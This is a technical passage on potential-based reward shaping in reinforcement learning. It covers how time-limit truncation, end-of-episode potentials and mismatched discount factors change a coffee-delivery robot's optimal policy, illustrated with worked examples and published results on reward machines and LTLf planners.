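In one of their tasks, which comes from an automaton, a robot with continuous movement must visit the entrances of two rooms in order and, if a door is open, go in and interact with the person inside, if there is one. Over five runs, a deep Q-learning agent did better with the shaping rewards than without them. The comparison includes no run with zero potential at the end, so it does not isolate the effect of the end term. The evidence for keeping that term therefore comes mainly from the map with eight rooms.

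## Time limits and episodes that end early

Training code usually stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, so that a lost robot does not wander forever. If the robot is carrying coffee at that moment, the episode stops in u1 although the task has not ended, which is called truncation. Termination happens in a terminal state, after which no more reward is possible.

The value of a truncated episode depends on the learner's objective. If the time limit is part of the task, as in a game with a clock, the objective is fixed-horizon and only the rewards up to the limit count. If the limit is used only for convenience in training, the objective is open-ended and the rewards the learner would have earned after the limit also count.

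Suppose a robot starts in u1 with γ = 0.9 and a limit of 10 steps. The corridor is crowded, so the robot has a 20% chance of delivering on step 10 and is otherwise outside the office door when time runs out. With a fixed horizon, trying to deliver has an expected return of 0.2 × 0.9⁹ = 0.077. With an open-ended objective, a robot that misses the limit delivers on step 11, which adds 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.279, for a total of 0.356. If the robot could instead hand the coffee to a passer-by on step 1 for a base reward of 0.2, it should do so under the fixed horizon but keep walking under the open-ended objective. The designer therefore has to choose the objective before deciding what to do with the potential.

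### The charge for unfinished work

Suppose the horizon is fixed, Φ(u1) = −1 and both terminal states have potential 0, as in the potentials of Toro Icarte and colleagues. The robot can try to deliver or break a decoration. The table gives the returns from u1, first with the usual potential at the cutoff and then with that potential set to 0.

| Outcome | Base return | Shaped, Φ(u1) = −1 at the cutoff | Shaped, 0 at the cutoff |
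|---|---|---|---|
| delivers on step 10 | 0.387 | 1.387 | 1.387 |
| runs out of time in u1 | 0 | 0.651 | 1.000 |
| trying to deliver (20% / 80%) | 0.077 | 0.799 | 1.077 |
| breaks a decoration | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With the usual potential, the robot does better by breaking the decoration. A run that stops in u1 has an end term of 0.9¹⁰ × (−1) = −0.349, which in effect penalizes the robot for still holding the coffee. Breaking a decoration leads to a terminal state with potential 0 and so avoids the penalty. If p is the chance of delivering on the last step, trying to deliver is better only when pγ⁹ exceeds (1 − p)γ¹⁰, so p must exceed γ/(1 + γ), or about 47%. Setting the potential to 0 at the cutoff removes the penalty, and trying is again better by 0.077, as in the base task.

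Other potentials reward unfinished work. If Φ(u1) = 3 and the terminal potentials are still 0, a robot that holds the coffee until the time limit collects an end term of 0.349 × 3 = 1.046. Shaping also subtracts the same 3 from the return of every run that starts in u1, so the best policy is to stand still with the coffee, which scores higher than delivering it on the first step for a base reward of 1.

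Grześ counts any state in which a step limit stops a run as a terminal state, so his rule of a zero final potential already covers the fixed horizon. The rule does not require the learner to know how much time is left. A learner without that information may well act badly in the last few steps, since the best action depends on it. Shaping neither causes nor corrects this, because the update on a final step drops both the value and the potential of the next state, so the shaped Q-values are still the unshaped ones minus Φ(s).

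### Learners that bootstrap at the cutoff

A learner with an open-ended objective should not treat the cutoff as the end of the task, so setting the potential to 0 there is a mistake. The learner can instead bootstrap from its value estimate for the last state.

Let the last step lead from s to s′ with base reward r, and let V be the value function of the base task. Without shaping, the learner moves its estimate towards r + γV(s′). Since the shaped Q-function is the base one minus Φ(s), the shaped learner should move towards

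r + γV(s′) − Φ(s).

Its value estimate for s′ comes from the shaped task, so once it is accurate it equals V(s′) − Φ(s′). If the code uses some number x as the potential of s′, the learner actually moves towards

r + [γx − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r + γV(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[x − Φ(s′)].

The last term is the error. It is zero when x = Φ(s′) and −γΦ(s′) when x = 0. If the learner doesn't bootstrap, the bracket containing V(s′) is absent and the target should be r − Φ(s). The error is then γx, so x has to be 0.

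| Value of s′ at the cutoff | Potential of s′ | Error in the last update | Error if Φ(s′) = −1, γ = 0.9 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not used | set to 0 | 0 | 0 | correct for a fixed horizon |
| not used | kept | γΦ(s′) | −0.9 | wrong |
| bootstrapped | set to 0 | −γΦ(s′) | +0.9 | wrong |
| bootstrapped | kept | 0 | 0 | correct for an open-ended task |

The code should use the potential of the last state exactly when it uses that state's value. In a true terminal state, it should use neither. Code with a single flag for both kinds of ending can't follow this rule, because the flag doesn't distinguish finishing the task from reaching the time limit.

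The rule also holds for algorithms that add up several observed rewards before bootstrapping. Over n steps, the discounted shaping rewards leave a final term of γⁿΦ(s_n), which cancels the −γⁿΦ(s_n) from the discounted value estimate.

In the corridor example, zeroing the potential while bootstrapping makes running out of time look better than delivering. The robot outside the door has a base value of 1 and a shaped value of 2. If it runs out of time, its shaped return is 1 + 0.349 × 2 = 1.70, when it should be 1.35. If it delivers on step 10, its shaped return is 1.39.

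This error can keep a robot from ever delivering. Suppose that γ = 0.9, every episode starts in u1 next to the office and has a limit of 5 steps, and the robot can deliver or wait. Delivering has a shaped value of 2. Waiting normally earns a shaping reward of 0.1, but the wait that hits the limit earns 1 if the potential is zeroed there. A robot that always waits then averages 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 per step. A learner without a clock that bootstraps at every step, including the last, gives waiting the value W = 0.28 + 0.9W, so W = 2.8 and waiting looks better than delivering. With the potential kept, W is only 1. With the potential zeroed, a robot that always waits will keep preferring to wait for any limit up to 8 steps at γ = 0.9, and for any limit up to 98 steps at γ = 0.99.

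Keeping the potential removes the error only once the value estimate is accurate. If the value table starts at 0, it initially adds nothing to the target at the cutoff, which is then r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). By Wiewiora's equivalence, this is the same as an unshaped learner whose initial estimate of the base value of s′ is Φ(s′). Later updates correct this estimate because other episodes pass through s′ before they reach the time limit.

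### Planners with a short lookahead

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead, acts, and then replans also stops its simulated runs in unfinished states, often with no value estimate to use there. If it keeps the potential at those states, Φ takes the place of the missing estimate. This would be an error in a fixed-horizon task but can be useful when the real task continues.

Suppose the robot plans three steps ahead, with coffee two steps away and the office four steps beyond that. No three-step plan earns any base reward. With the distance potentials Φ(u0) = −2 and Φ(u1) = −1, a plan that picks up the coffee scores 0.729 × (−1) + 2 = 1.27, and a plan that does not scores 0.729 × (−2) + 2 = 0.54, so the planner picks up the coffee. If the potential at the end of the plan is set to 0, both plans score 2 and the planner has no reason to prefer either.

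The choice of potential matters much more here than it did for Q-learning. With Φ(u0) = −0.9 and Φ(u1) = −1, the plan that fetches coffee scores 0.17 and the other plan scores 0.24. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the minus sign to reduce optimistic starting values, but here it would lead a short-sighted planner to reject the plan that fetches coffee.

Eck, Soh and colleagues applied shaping to such planners in 2013, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*. In a POMDP, the agent cannot see the state and acts on a belief about it instead. In their test problem, RockSample, an agent inspects rocks of unknown quality. It receives a reward of 10 for sampling a good rock, −10 for sampling a bad one, and 10 for leaving the grid. A planner with a short horizon tends to take the certain 10 for leaving and miss the rocks. One of their potentials favours beliefs in which the agent is certain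 about the rocks before it leaves. This potential raised the unshaped reward considerably, and at the shortest horizons all three of their potentials beat planning without shaping.

In the same paper, they claim that optimising the shaped reward still optimises the original one, but their own experiment suggests otherwise for a fixed short horizon. They searched the complete tree of plans up to the horizon, so shaping could have helped only by breaking ties or changing which plan scored highest. Grześ reports that a later theorem by Eck and colleagues establishes invariance only as the horizon goes to infinity. Fischer and Taş (2020) also restrict the claim to infinite horizons in *Information Particle Filter Tree*, which describes a planner whose potential measures how much information a belief contains.

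If the largest and smallest potentials differ by B, the end terms of any two H-step plans differ by at most γ^H B. The plan that is best with shaping therefore falls short of the best H-step plan by at most that amount in unshaped return. For B = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.35 at 10 steps and 0.005 at 50, but with γ = 1 it stays at 1 however long the episode is.

### The last step in planning with LTLf rewards

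A planner whose lookahead is shorter than the task's fixed horizon can keep the potential at the end of its lookahead as a hint. It can still preserve the optimal policy by setting the potential to 0 at the task's horizon.

In the 2017 technical report *Decision-Making with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Camacho, Chen and colleagues apply automaton-based shaping to fixed-horizon tasks. They compile LTLf formulas into automata and split each step into three phases: the agent acts, the automata update, and the agent receives its reward. They adjust the discount factor to match. In the last reward phase, they force the agent to take a special ending action. Its shaping reward is minus the potential of the previous automaton state, which is equivalent to setting the potential to 0 at the horizon.

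Their example is a care robot that earns 100 if its patient takes medication after lunch. The potentials are 0 at the start, 50 after lunch and 100 after the medication. With γ = 1 and no correction, a robot that runs out of time between lunch and medication would keep 50 points, half the reward for a task it has not completed. The correction takes those 50 points back on the last step.

The extended version, *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018), repeats the construction. But a two-page conference paper with the same title (Camacho and colleagues, 2017) states the invariance theorem without mentioning the last step. Anyone who builds a finite-horizon planner from that paper alone will get the uncorrected end term if the potentials are nonzero at the horizon.

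They also suggest multiplying the potential by (T − k)/T at step k of a T-step task, to encourage early success. This factor reaches 0 at the horizon, so the correction at the end is automatic. In the ten-step coffee task, Φ(u1) would rise gradually from −1 to −0.1 before the last step and then to 0. The total shaping stays the same, but the planner receives it throughout the episode instead of in one jump on the last step.

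Camacho and colleagues tested shaping with PROST, a planner for finite-horizon tasks, and with basic UCT, the algorithm PROST is based on. UCT simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. In their academic-advising task, a student must pass every course, taking each only after its prerequisites, and earns a reward only on completing all the courses. The potential rises with the number of courses passed and drops to 0 if the student violates a prerequisite. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 30, without and with shaping.

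| Planner | 8 courses | 9 courses | 12 courses | 16 courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROST, iterative deepening | 30 → 30 | 30 → 30 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 30 |
| PROST, depth-first | 30 → 30 | 30 → 30 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 30 |
| PROST, 2014 competition | 30 → 30 | 2 → 30 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 30 |
| PROST, 2011 competition | 30 → 30 | 27 → 30 | 2 → 30 | 0 → 30 |
| Basic UCT | 0 → 30 | 0 → 29 | 0 → 29 | 0 → 30 |

On the two larger problems, 2 of 300 runs succeeded without shaping and 299 of 300 succeeded with it. The shaped version of basic UCT looked only three steps ahead, so its success must have come mostly from the potential at the end of the lookahead.

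Their other task is a wildfire on a 3 × 3 grid. A ten-step run earns 100 points for each cell that never burns for more than two turns in a row. Doing nothing scores 263 on average. Basic UCT scored 423 without shaping and 527 with it. The PROST versions scored between 617 and 637 with shaping but ran out of their 512 MB of memory without it.

These results are strong evidence that shaping helps a short-sighted planner, but they do not test the correction at the last step. In the wildfire task, the potential is 100 for each formula in an accepting state and 0 otherwise, and every run lasts ten steps. An uncorrected end term would multiply the base reward by the same factor in every run, so the ranking of policies would not change. The experiments also use a version that merges the three phases into one, and the paper does not explain how that version handles the last step.

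### Stopping when a safety formula fails

The wildfire formulas are safety formulas, which require that something bad never happens. Once a run violates one, the automaton stays in a rejecting state whatever happens later. Many designers end the episode at that point. Whether this is termination or truncation depends on the rewards the run could still have received, not on the formula.

If the whole task is to avoid decorations and deliver coffee, no reward can be earned after a decoration breaks. That state is terminal, so its value and potential are both 0. In the wildfire task, when a cell burns for three turns, its 100 points are lost, but up to 800 remain available in the other eight cells. Ending the episode there is truncation, and giving the state a value of 0 would ignore the points still available.

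Bootstrapping at a violation is harder than bootstrapping at a time limit. If every episode stops at the first violation, the learner never acts from a violated state, so a table that starts at 0 keeps a value of 0 there. If the potential is kept, the learner always uses Φ as its guess for the rest of the task. With a potential of −100 at the rejecting state, the guess is −100, however much the robot could still earn. The learner can correct this only if some episodes continue past a violation.

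For safety formulas, the uncorrected end term often affects the runs that succeed. Camacho and colleagues suggest a potential of 0 for rejecting states that a run cannot leave and a positive constant for all other states. With these potentials, a run that stays safe until the time limit needs a correction, but one that stops at a violation does not.

Suppose that the safe state has potential 1 and that the robot earns 0.5 on step 10 if it has broken nothing. It can instead grab a parcel on step 1 for 0.3, breaking a decoration and ending the task. At γ = 0.9, the parcel is worth 0.3 and staying safe is worth 0.5 × 0.387 = 0.194. If the potential is kept at the time limit, the parcel scores 0.3 − 1 = −0.70 and staying safe scores 0.194 + 0.349 − 1 = −0.46, so the robot stays safe. If the potential is set to 0 at the limit, staying safe scores −0.81 and the robot prefers the parcel, as it does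 under the base reward alone. If the designer thinks that safety deserves more than 0.194, it is better to increase the base reward for it, because the 0.349 added by keeping the potential just happens to depend on the time limit.

### Paying back a bonus at the end

Some useful bonuses, commonly those for visiting places the agent has rarely seen, are not differences of any potential on states. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, correct the reward at the last step of the episode so that such bonuses don't change which policies are optimal.

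Let F_t be the bonus at step t, counting from 0, and let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t onwards. Then F_t = U_t − γU_(t+1), which has the form of a shaping reward with potential −U_t. Any sequence of bonuses is therefore already potential-based within an episode, except at its end. The correction pays the bonuses as usual until the last of the N steps, and there replaces the bonus with

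−(F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ).

This exactly cancels every earlier bonus when discounted back to the start, so each run's return equals its base return. For example, suppose a robot gets a bonus of 0.5 for picking up coffee on step 2. If the episode ends on step 4, the robot then loses 0.5/0.9² = 0.617. Both amounts equal 0.45 when discounted to the start. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions, which holds for most exploration bonuses.

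Forbes and colleagues derive this from a more general condition than a zero final potential. At every step t, the expected value of γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t must not depend on the agent's action at that step. With a potential on product states, the simple way to meet this condition is to set the final value to 0. With their bonuses, both terms can depend on the action as long as the effects cancel.

The amount subtracted at the end of an episode to cancel earlier bonuses can be very large. In a 640-step episode at γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.005 from the first step means subtracting about 3.1 on the last. Since most exploration bonuses are positive, the agent may also learn at first that all states near the end of an episode are bad. The paper therefore includes a normalised version, which subtracts the running average of past bonuses from each new one and cancels what is left at the end.

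They tested both versions in DoorKey, a gridworld in which the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. With the largest exploration bonus, the uncorrected version converged after 6.07 million training steps and then averaged 62.0 moves per episode. The normalised correction converged after 1.26 million steps and averaged 51.2 moves. The agent without a bonus and the agent with the plain correction failed to converge. With the smallest bonus and γ = 0.99, the uncorrected version converged fastest, but the agent without a bonus had the shortest episodes, at 35.9 moves, compared with 36.4 for the normalised correction and 37.3 for the uncorrected bonus. The normalised correction therefore reduced detours relative to the uncorrected bonus in both settings, but sped up learning only in the first.

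In Cliff Walking, where the agent has to reach a goal along the edge of a cliff, the normalised version matched the return of an agent without a bonus, while the plain version never reached the goal. Forbes and colleagues attribute this failure to the early bias against late states. Another possible cause is that their tabular Q-learner could not observe how much bonus would be subtracted, since that amount depends on the whole episode. An invariant return does not guarantee correct one-step updates when the learner cannot observe what the potential depends on, as with a hidden automaton state.

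The bootstrapping rule applies here too. In the corrected task, an accurate value estimate before the episode ends already includes the deduction of shaping reward still to come. A learner that bootstraps at a time limit should therefore not apply the deduction there as well, and its state needs to include the amount to be deducted.

A shaping bonus can be cancelled before the last step of the episode. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) let the designer choose when to subtract each bonus from later rewards, all at once or in parts. Because later rewards are discounted, cancelling a bonus of 0.1 two steps later at γ = 0.9 means subtracting 0.1/0.9² = 0.123. No bonus can be subtracted before the agent receives it, and every bonus must be fully cancelled by the end of the episode. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based shaping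 reward that preserves the optimal policies can take this form. If a time limit stops the episode before a bonus has been fully cancelled, and the learner does not bootstrap, the remainder must be subtracted on the last step.

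## Shaping with a different discount factor from the learner's

Code that cancels a bonus two steps late has to divide it by γ², so it needs the learner's discount factor. Ordinary potential-based shaping needs it too, because γ appears in the shaping reward F. In many programs, a wrapper around the environment computes F using its own discount setting, separate from the learner's. Below, γ_F is the discount factor in the shaping reward and γ is the one in the learner's return.

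### The standing reward

Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) gives

F = γ_F Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ_F − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracket is correct shaping, which changes no optimal policy. The last term is a standing reward, which the learner receives at every step in proportion to the potential of the state it arrives in. If terminal states have potential 0 and the episode ends on step N, then

shaped return = base return − Φ(s₀) + (γ_F − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γ^(N−2)Φ(s_(N−1))].

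The terms in the last bracket do not cancel, so the learner maximises the base reward plus a second reward that depends on which automaton states it spends its time in.

The learner gains reward by staying in automaton states with a high positive potential if γ_F is too large, and loses reward by staying there if γ_F is too small. Both effects reverse for negative potentials, such as Φ(u1) = −1.

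The loss from mismatched discount factors is bounded. Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest potentials, including the potential of 0 assigned when an episode ends. Two policies can differ in total standing reward by at most |γ_F − γ|R/(1 − γ), so the optimal policy of the shaped task falls short of the base optimum by at most this amount. Because the bound divides by 1 − γ, even a small mismatch can allow a large loss when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and γ_F = 0.995, the bound is half of R.

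### When holding the coffee beats delivering it

Suppose the robot is in u1, next to the office, and can deliver now for a base reward of 1 or hold the coffee forever. Delivering now ends the episode before any standing reward arrives, so its shaped return is 1 − Φ(u1). Holding the coffee has a base return of 0 and collects (γ_F − γ)Φ(u1) at every step, which adds up to (γ_F − γ)Φ(u1)/(1 − γ). Both returns include −Φ(u1), so holding wins when

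(γ_F − γ)Φ(u1) > 1 − γ.

| Learner's γ | γ_F in the shaping | Holding the coffee wins if |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | Φ(u1) > 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | Φ(u1) > 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | Φ(u1) > 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | Φ(u1) > 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Φ(u1) < −1 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | Φ(u1) < −0.11 |

A designer can end up in the last row by copying published shaping rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues print the shaping reward on each transition in their figure of the coffee machine, including 0.1 for each step of waiting in u1. These numbers are correct only for γ = 0.9. If a designer copies them and trains with γ = 0.99, waiting forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, while delivering immediately is worth 2.

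### Plain differences of potentials

The most common mismatch is probably γ_F = 1, which makes the shaping reward Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This is correct for an undiscounted return, and it looks natural because the robot earns something for progress and nothing for standing still. With γ below 1, it adds an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step to the policy-invariant shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a paper on navigation with a limited view, splits correct shaping into a progress term, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). One of its potentials is minus the remaining path length divided by the path length at the start. With γ = 0.99, the per-step term gives the agent a reward of 0.01 for each step at the starting distance, even if it stands still. Adding 1 to the potential does not change the progress term but turns the per-step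 bonus into a penalty.

Correct shaping needs the per-step reward for standing still, though a designer may be tempted to delete it because it looks like a mistake. If Φ(u1) = 3 and terminal states have potential 0, the robot receives a shaping reward of −3 when it delivers. Because the learner discounts later rewards, delaying delivery shrinks this penalty. At γ = 0.9, correct shaping gives −0.3 for each step of waiting, which exactly cancels the benefit of the delay. A plain difference of potentials gives 0 for waiting, so the robot can keep shrinking the penalty by putting off delivery indefinitely.

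With the plain difference, holding the coffee forever is worth 0, and delivering it on step N is worth γ^(N−1)(1 − Φ(u1)). If Φ(u1) exceeds 1, every delivery has a negative value. Discounting reduces the magnitude of that value but doesn't change its sign, so the threshold is 1 for every γ below 1. The same comparison applies at γ = 1, but in that case the guarantee already requires every policy to end.

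A potential below 1 can still change the optimal policy. Let Φ(u1) = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the robot can deliver now for a base reward of 1 or on the next step for 1.05. The base returns are 1 and 0.945, so delivering now is better. Shaping with the plain difference in potential changes these values to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and 0.9 × (1.05 − 0.6) = 0.405, so the robot waits.

Negative potentials cause the opposite problem. With Φ(u1) = −1, the robot in effect loses 0.1 in reward for each step it carries coffee, and it can avoid this loss by ending the episode. Breaking a decoration on the first step is worth 1, and delivering on step N is worth 2 × 0.9^(N−1), which is 1.06 for N = 7 and 0.96 for N = 8. If the office is eight or more steps away and a decoration is one step away, the robot breaks the decoration, although this is never the better choice in the base task.

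The same problem can occur without a terminal state if the automaton has loops. Take the formula □(c → ◇o) from above, with Φ(q0) = 0 when no coffee is outstanding and Φ(q1) = −1 when one is. Suppose each delivery has a base reward of 0.1 and the office is one step from the coffee machine. With a plain difference and γ = 0.9, picking up a coffee earns −1 and delivering it one step later earns 1.1, which is worth 0.99 at pickup. The two together lose 0.01, so the robot never picks up a coffee. With correct shaping, the pickup earns −0.9 and the delivery is still worth 0.99, so the robot gains 0.09, which is the base reward discounted by one step.

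### How a nonzero accepting potential hides the error

This example reuses the coffee potentials that peak at acceptance, with Φ(u0) = 2, Φ(u1) = 3 and a potential of 4 at the good terminal state. The table shows the results of shaping with a plain difference in potential, first with the good terminal state's potential left at 4 and then with it set to 0. The bad terminal state has potential 0 throughout, and γ = 0.9.

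| Run | Base return | Plain difference, 4 at acceptance | Plain difference, 0 at acceptance | Correct factor, 0 at acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee on step 2, delivery on step 4 | 0.729 | 2.358 | −0.558 | −1.271 |
| coffee on step 2, then holds it forever | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | −2.000 |
| wanders forever without coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.000 |
| breaks a decoration on step 1 | 0 | −2.000 | −2.000 | −2.000 |

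With both mistakes in the code, the robot delivers its coffee and nothing looks wrong. The shaping reward on delivery is 4 − 3 = 1, which encourages delivery. Suppose the designer then learns that terminal potentials must be 0. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), for instance, gives this as the only requirement on the potential in tasks with finite episodes. With the terminal potential set to 0, the delivery step earns 1 − 3 = −2, and the robot picks up the coffee and keeps it. The designer could easily conclude that the rule about terminal states is wrong and put the 4 back.

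Correcting the discount factor first is safer. With γ_F = 0.9 and the terminal potential still at 4, the delivery in the table scores 1.353 and each of the other runs scores −2, so the robot keeps delivering. Setting the terminal potential to 0 then removes the end term.

The version with two mistakes passes a simple test but can still make the robot choose the wrong route. Its shaping effectively adds a bonus of 1 for picking up coffee and another 1 for delivering it. Suppose one coffee machine is 2 steps away and lets the robot deliver on step 10, while another is 5 steps away but closer to the office, so the robot can deliver on step 8. Without shaping, the returns are 0.387 for the first machine and 0.478 for the second, so the second is better. With shaping, they are 0.9 + 2 × 0.387 = 1.675 and 0.656 + 2 × 0.478 = 1.613, so the first appears better. Toro Icarte and colleagues found the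 same mistake in their hierarchical method, but here the reward causes it.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on reward functions written by language models, describes both kinds of damage. A one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate through repetition, but it can still change which trajectory the agent prefers. Bonuses given at every step are worse in tasks that end, because they can encourage the agent to prolong the run.

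### A discount factor that may differ

Camacho and colleagues compute the potential by value iteration over the reward machine, using a discount factor that need not match the learner's. This factor affects only the values of Φ, and the telescoping argument works for any fixed, bounded potential.

For example, value iteration at 0.8 gives v(u0) = 0.8 and v(u1) = 1 for the coffee machine, so Φ(u0) = −0.8 and Φ(u1) = −1. If the learner and the shaping reward both use 0.9, a robot that picks up coffee on step 2 and delivers it on step 4 receives shaped rewards of 0.08, −0.1, 0.1 and 2. Their discounted sum is 1.529, which is the base return of 0.729 plus 0.8, as expected. The only visible change is that picking up the coffee earns −0.1 instead of 0, which may affect how fast the robot learns.

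For an undiscounted task, the two discount factors have to differ. Toro Icarte and colleagues allow γ = 1 in the task but require a factor below 1 for the value iteration. With a factor of 1, u0 and u1 would both have a value of 1, so their potentials would be equal. In a machine that gives a reward on every loop, the values would grow without limit.

Code that uses the value-iteration discount factor in F, instead of the learner's, can break policy invariance. With 0.8 in F and 0.9 in the learner, each step in u1 earns an extra reward of (0.8 − 0.9) × (−1) = 0.1. Holding the coffee forever then has a shaped return of 2, the same as delivering it immediately.

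### Steps of different lengths

Even when the code uses the same γ everywhere, that γ can apply to different lengths of time. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on reward models for robotic manipulation, writes the discount factor for a step of duration h as exp(−λh), with a fixed rate λ. A step one third as long therefore needs the factor γ^(1/3), and a move that lasts k steps needs γ^k. If an engineer doubles a robot's control frequency and wants to keep the same discounting per second, a γ of 0.9 must become 0.949 in both the learner and the shaping reward.

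#### Three substeps for one step

Camacho and colleagues compile each time step into three phases, and the planner discounts at every phase. They therefore triple the horizon from T to 3T and change the planner's discount factor to γ^(1/3), so that three phases together discount by γ. At γ = 0.9, the new factor is 0.9655.

Their shaping reward correctly uses the original γ, because they add the reward only once per original step. Their construction stores a copy of the previous automaton state, and the shaping compares the current state with that copy in the reward phase. Consecutive shaping rewards are three substeps apart, so the planner discounts the second by γ relative to the first, and the potentials cancel.

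The error would appear if someone added an ordinary shaping wrapper, which computes F at every substep, to the compiled task and left the wrapper's discount factor at 0.9. The standing reward would then be (0.9 − 0.9655)Φ(s′) = −0.0655Φ(s′) per substep, or about −0.19Φ over a whole original step spent in one automaton state. In the care robot example, the potential is 50 between lunch and medication, so the robot would lose about 9.5 points too many on each original step between them.

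In the coffee task with Φ(u1) = −1, the error makes the robot keep the coffee. Each substep of waiting gives a reward of 0.1 instead of the correct 0.0345, so holding the coffee forever has a discounted return of 0.1/0.0345 = 2.90. Delivering it on the next original step gives 0.1 for the action, 1 when the automaton moves to acceptance and a base reward of 1 in the reward phase, for a discounted return of 0.1 + 0.966 + 0.932 = 2.00.

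In the merged version that Camacho and colleagues used for their experiments, each transition lasts one original step, so the planner and the shaping should both use γ itself. When γ = 1, the distinction disappears because the cube root of 1 is 1.

#### Options that last several steps

An option is a policy for a subtask, such as fetching coffee, that a higher-level policy can select as if it were a single action. If an option starts in s and ends k steps later in s′, the one-step shaping rewards along the way telescope to

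γ^k Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The higher-level learner should receive exactly this amount. In the hierarchical algorithm of Toro Icarte and colleagues, this happens automatically if the reward at each step already includes F, because the algorithm adds up the rewards within an option, each discounted from the option's start, and multiplies the value of the next state by γ^k.

A designer who instead adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) once per k-step option makes an error of (γ − γ^k)Φ(s′). The error is zero when k = 1, but 0.551Φ(s′) when k = 10 and γ = 0.9. Because it grows with k, positive potentials bias the learner towards slower options.

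Suppose the robot has one option for each of two coffee machines, 2 steps and 5 steps away, and both machines are 4 steps from the office. It delivers on step 6 or step 9, so the base returns are 0.590 and 0.430. With Φ(u0) = 2, Φ(u1) = 3 and 0 at the end, the errors are (0.9 − 0.81) × 3 = 0.27 for the near machine and (0.9 − 0.590) × 3 = 0.93 for the far one. Adding these errors to the base returns and subtracting Φ(u0) gives shaped returns of −1.14 and −0.64, so the robot walks to the far machine.

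Shaping also affects the policies inside the options, where it leaves an end term. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an option a bonus of 1 when it produces the intended machine transition, and its learning target stops there, with no value for the next state. Without shaping, fetching coffee in k steps is worth 0.9^(k−1) to the option, and wandering forever is worth 0. If the option's reward also includes F, with Φ(u0) = −0.9 and Φ(u1) = −1, fetching coffee is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^(k−1) and wandering is worth 0.9. Fetching coffee is still worth more, but the difference is only a tenth as large.

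This could be one reason why shaping made Toro Icarte and colleagues' hierarchical method worse on the office grid under most settings they tried, even though it improved their other two tabular methods. They could not explain the result. This explanation depends on whether the options received the shaped reward, which is unclear because the pseudocode doesn't include the shaped version. If the options did receive it, setting the potential to 0 at the end of each option's own training episode would restore the full difference.

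### What to check in code and papers

A single logged number is enough to find γ_F. When the robot stays in an automaton state u, the shaping reward is (γ_F − 1)Φ(u), so

γ_F = 1 + F/Φ(u).

In the figure by Toro Icarte and colleagues, staying in u0, which has a potential of −0.9, gives a shaping reward of 0.09, so γ_F = 0.9. If the shaping reward for staying in a state with a nonzero potential is 0, then γ_F = 1. γ_F should equal the discount factor that the learner's update applies over the time the update covers.

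Researchers often plot the undiscounted sum of rewards in each episode, even when the learner uses a discount factor below 1. Shaping that is correct for γ = 0.9 doesn't telescope in that sum. With Φ(u1) = −1, a robot that waits 99 steps before delivering gets a plotted total of 9.9 + 2 = 11.9, while one that delivers immediately gets 2. The learner still prefers to deliver immediately. Plotting the base reward avoids this mismatch.

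The papers on reward machines discussed here use the same discount factor for shaping and learning. Camacho and colleagues and Toro Icarte and colleagues use 0.9 both in their worked shaping examples and for the learners they tested with shaping. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports rewards without the discount correction, but it acknowledges this and claims no policy invariance for them.

Other sources do not specify whether the shaping discount equals the learner's. *PGPO* (2026), which describes a training method for agents that act over many turns, calls the γ in F the "potential-difference discount", but a separate name is not evidence of a separate value. In the documentation for *Multi-Agent RLRM*, an open-source library for reward machines, the example trains a learner with γ = 0.99 and leaves the optional shaping off. Anyone who turns it on should check that the shaping code uses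 the same 0.99. The example's training loop also uses a single flag for termination and time limits, which has the drawback described earlier.

If a hyperparameter search varies the learner's γ but takes the shaping rewards from a stored table, the discount factors match only in the run that uses the table's γ. The search then compares different tasks as well as different settings. Computing F from the learner's own γ at each update prevents this. It also works when the learner's discount factor varies by state, as long as F uses the factor for the current transition.

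## Specifications on infinite runs and discounts that vary by state

Some tasks have no last step. Suppose a robot has to keep delivering coffee for as long as it runs and must never break a decoration. With m for a delivery and d for a decoration, the formula is

□¬d ∧ □◇m.

The second half, □◇m, means that at every point of the run another delivery is still to come. A finite run can violate the formula by breaking a decoration, but it can never satisfy it.

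A Büchi automaton checks such formulas by accepting an infinite run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton for the coffee formula has three states. It is in "delivered", the accepting state, after each step with a delivery and in "working" after each step without one, but it moves to "broken" and stays there once the robot breaks a decoration. The conditions that Büchi automata can check are called ω-regular objectives, and they include every LTL formula.

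For some formulas, such as ◇□a ("from some point on, always a"), the automaton has to guess when that point has come. The methods below use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which make all their guesses before they reach the part with the accepting states. The learner makes each guess by taking an extra action that changes the automaton state but not the environment.

### Frequent visits and likely success

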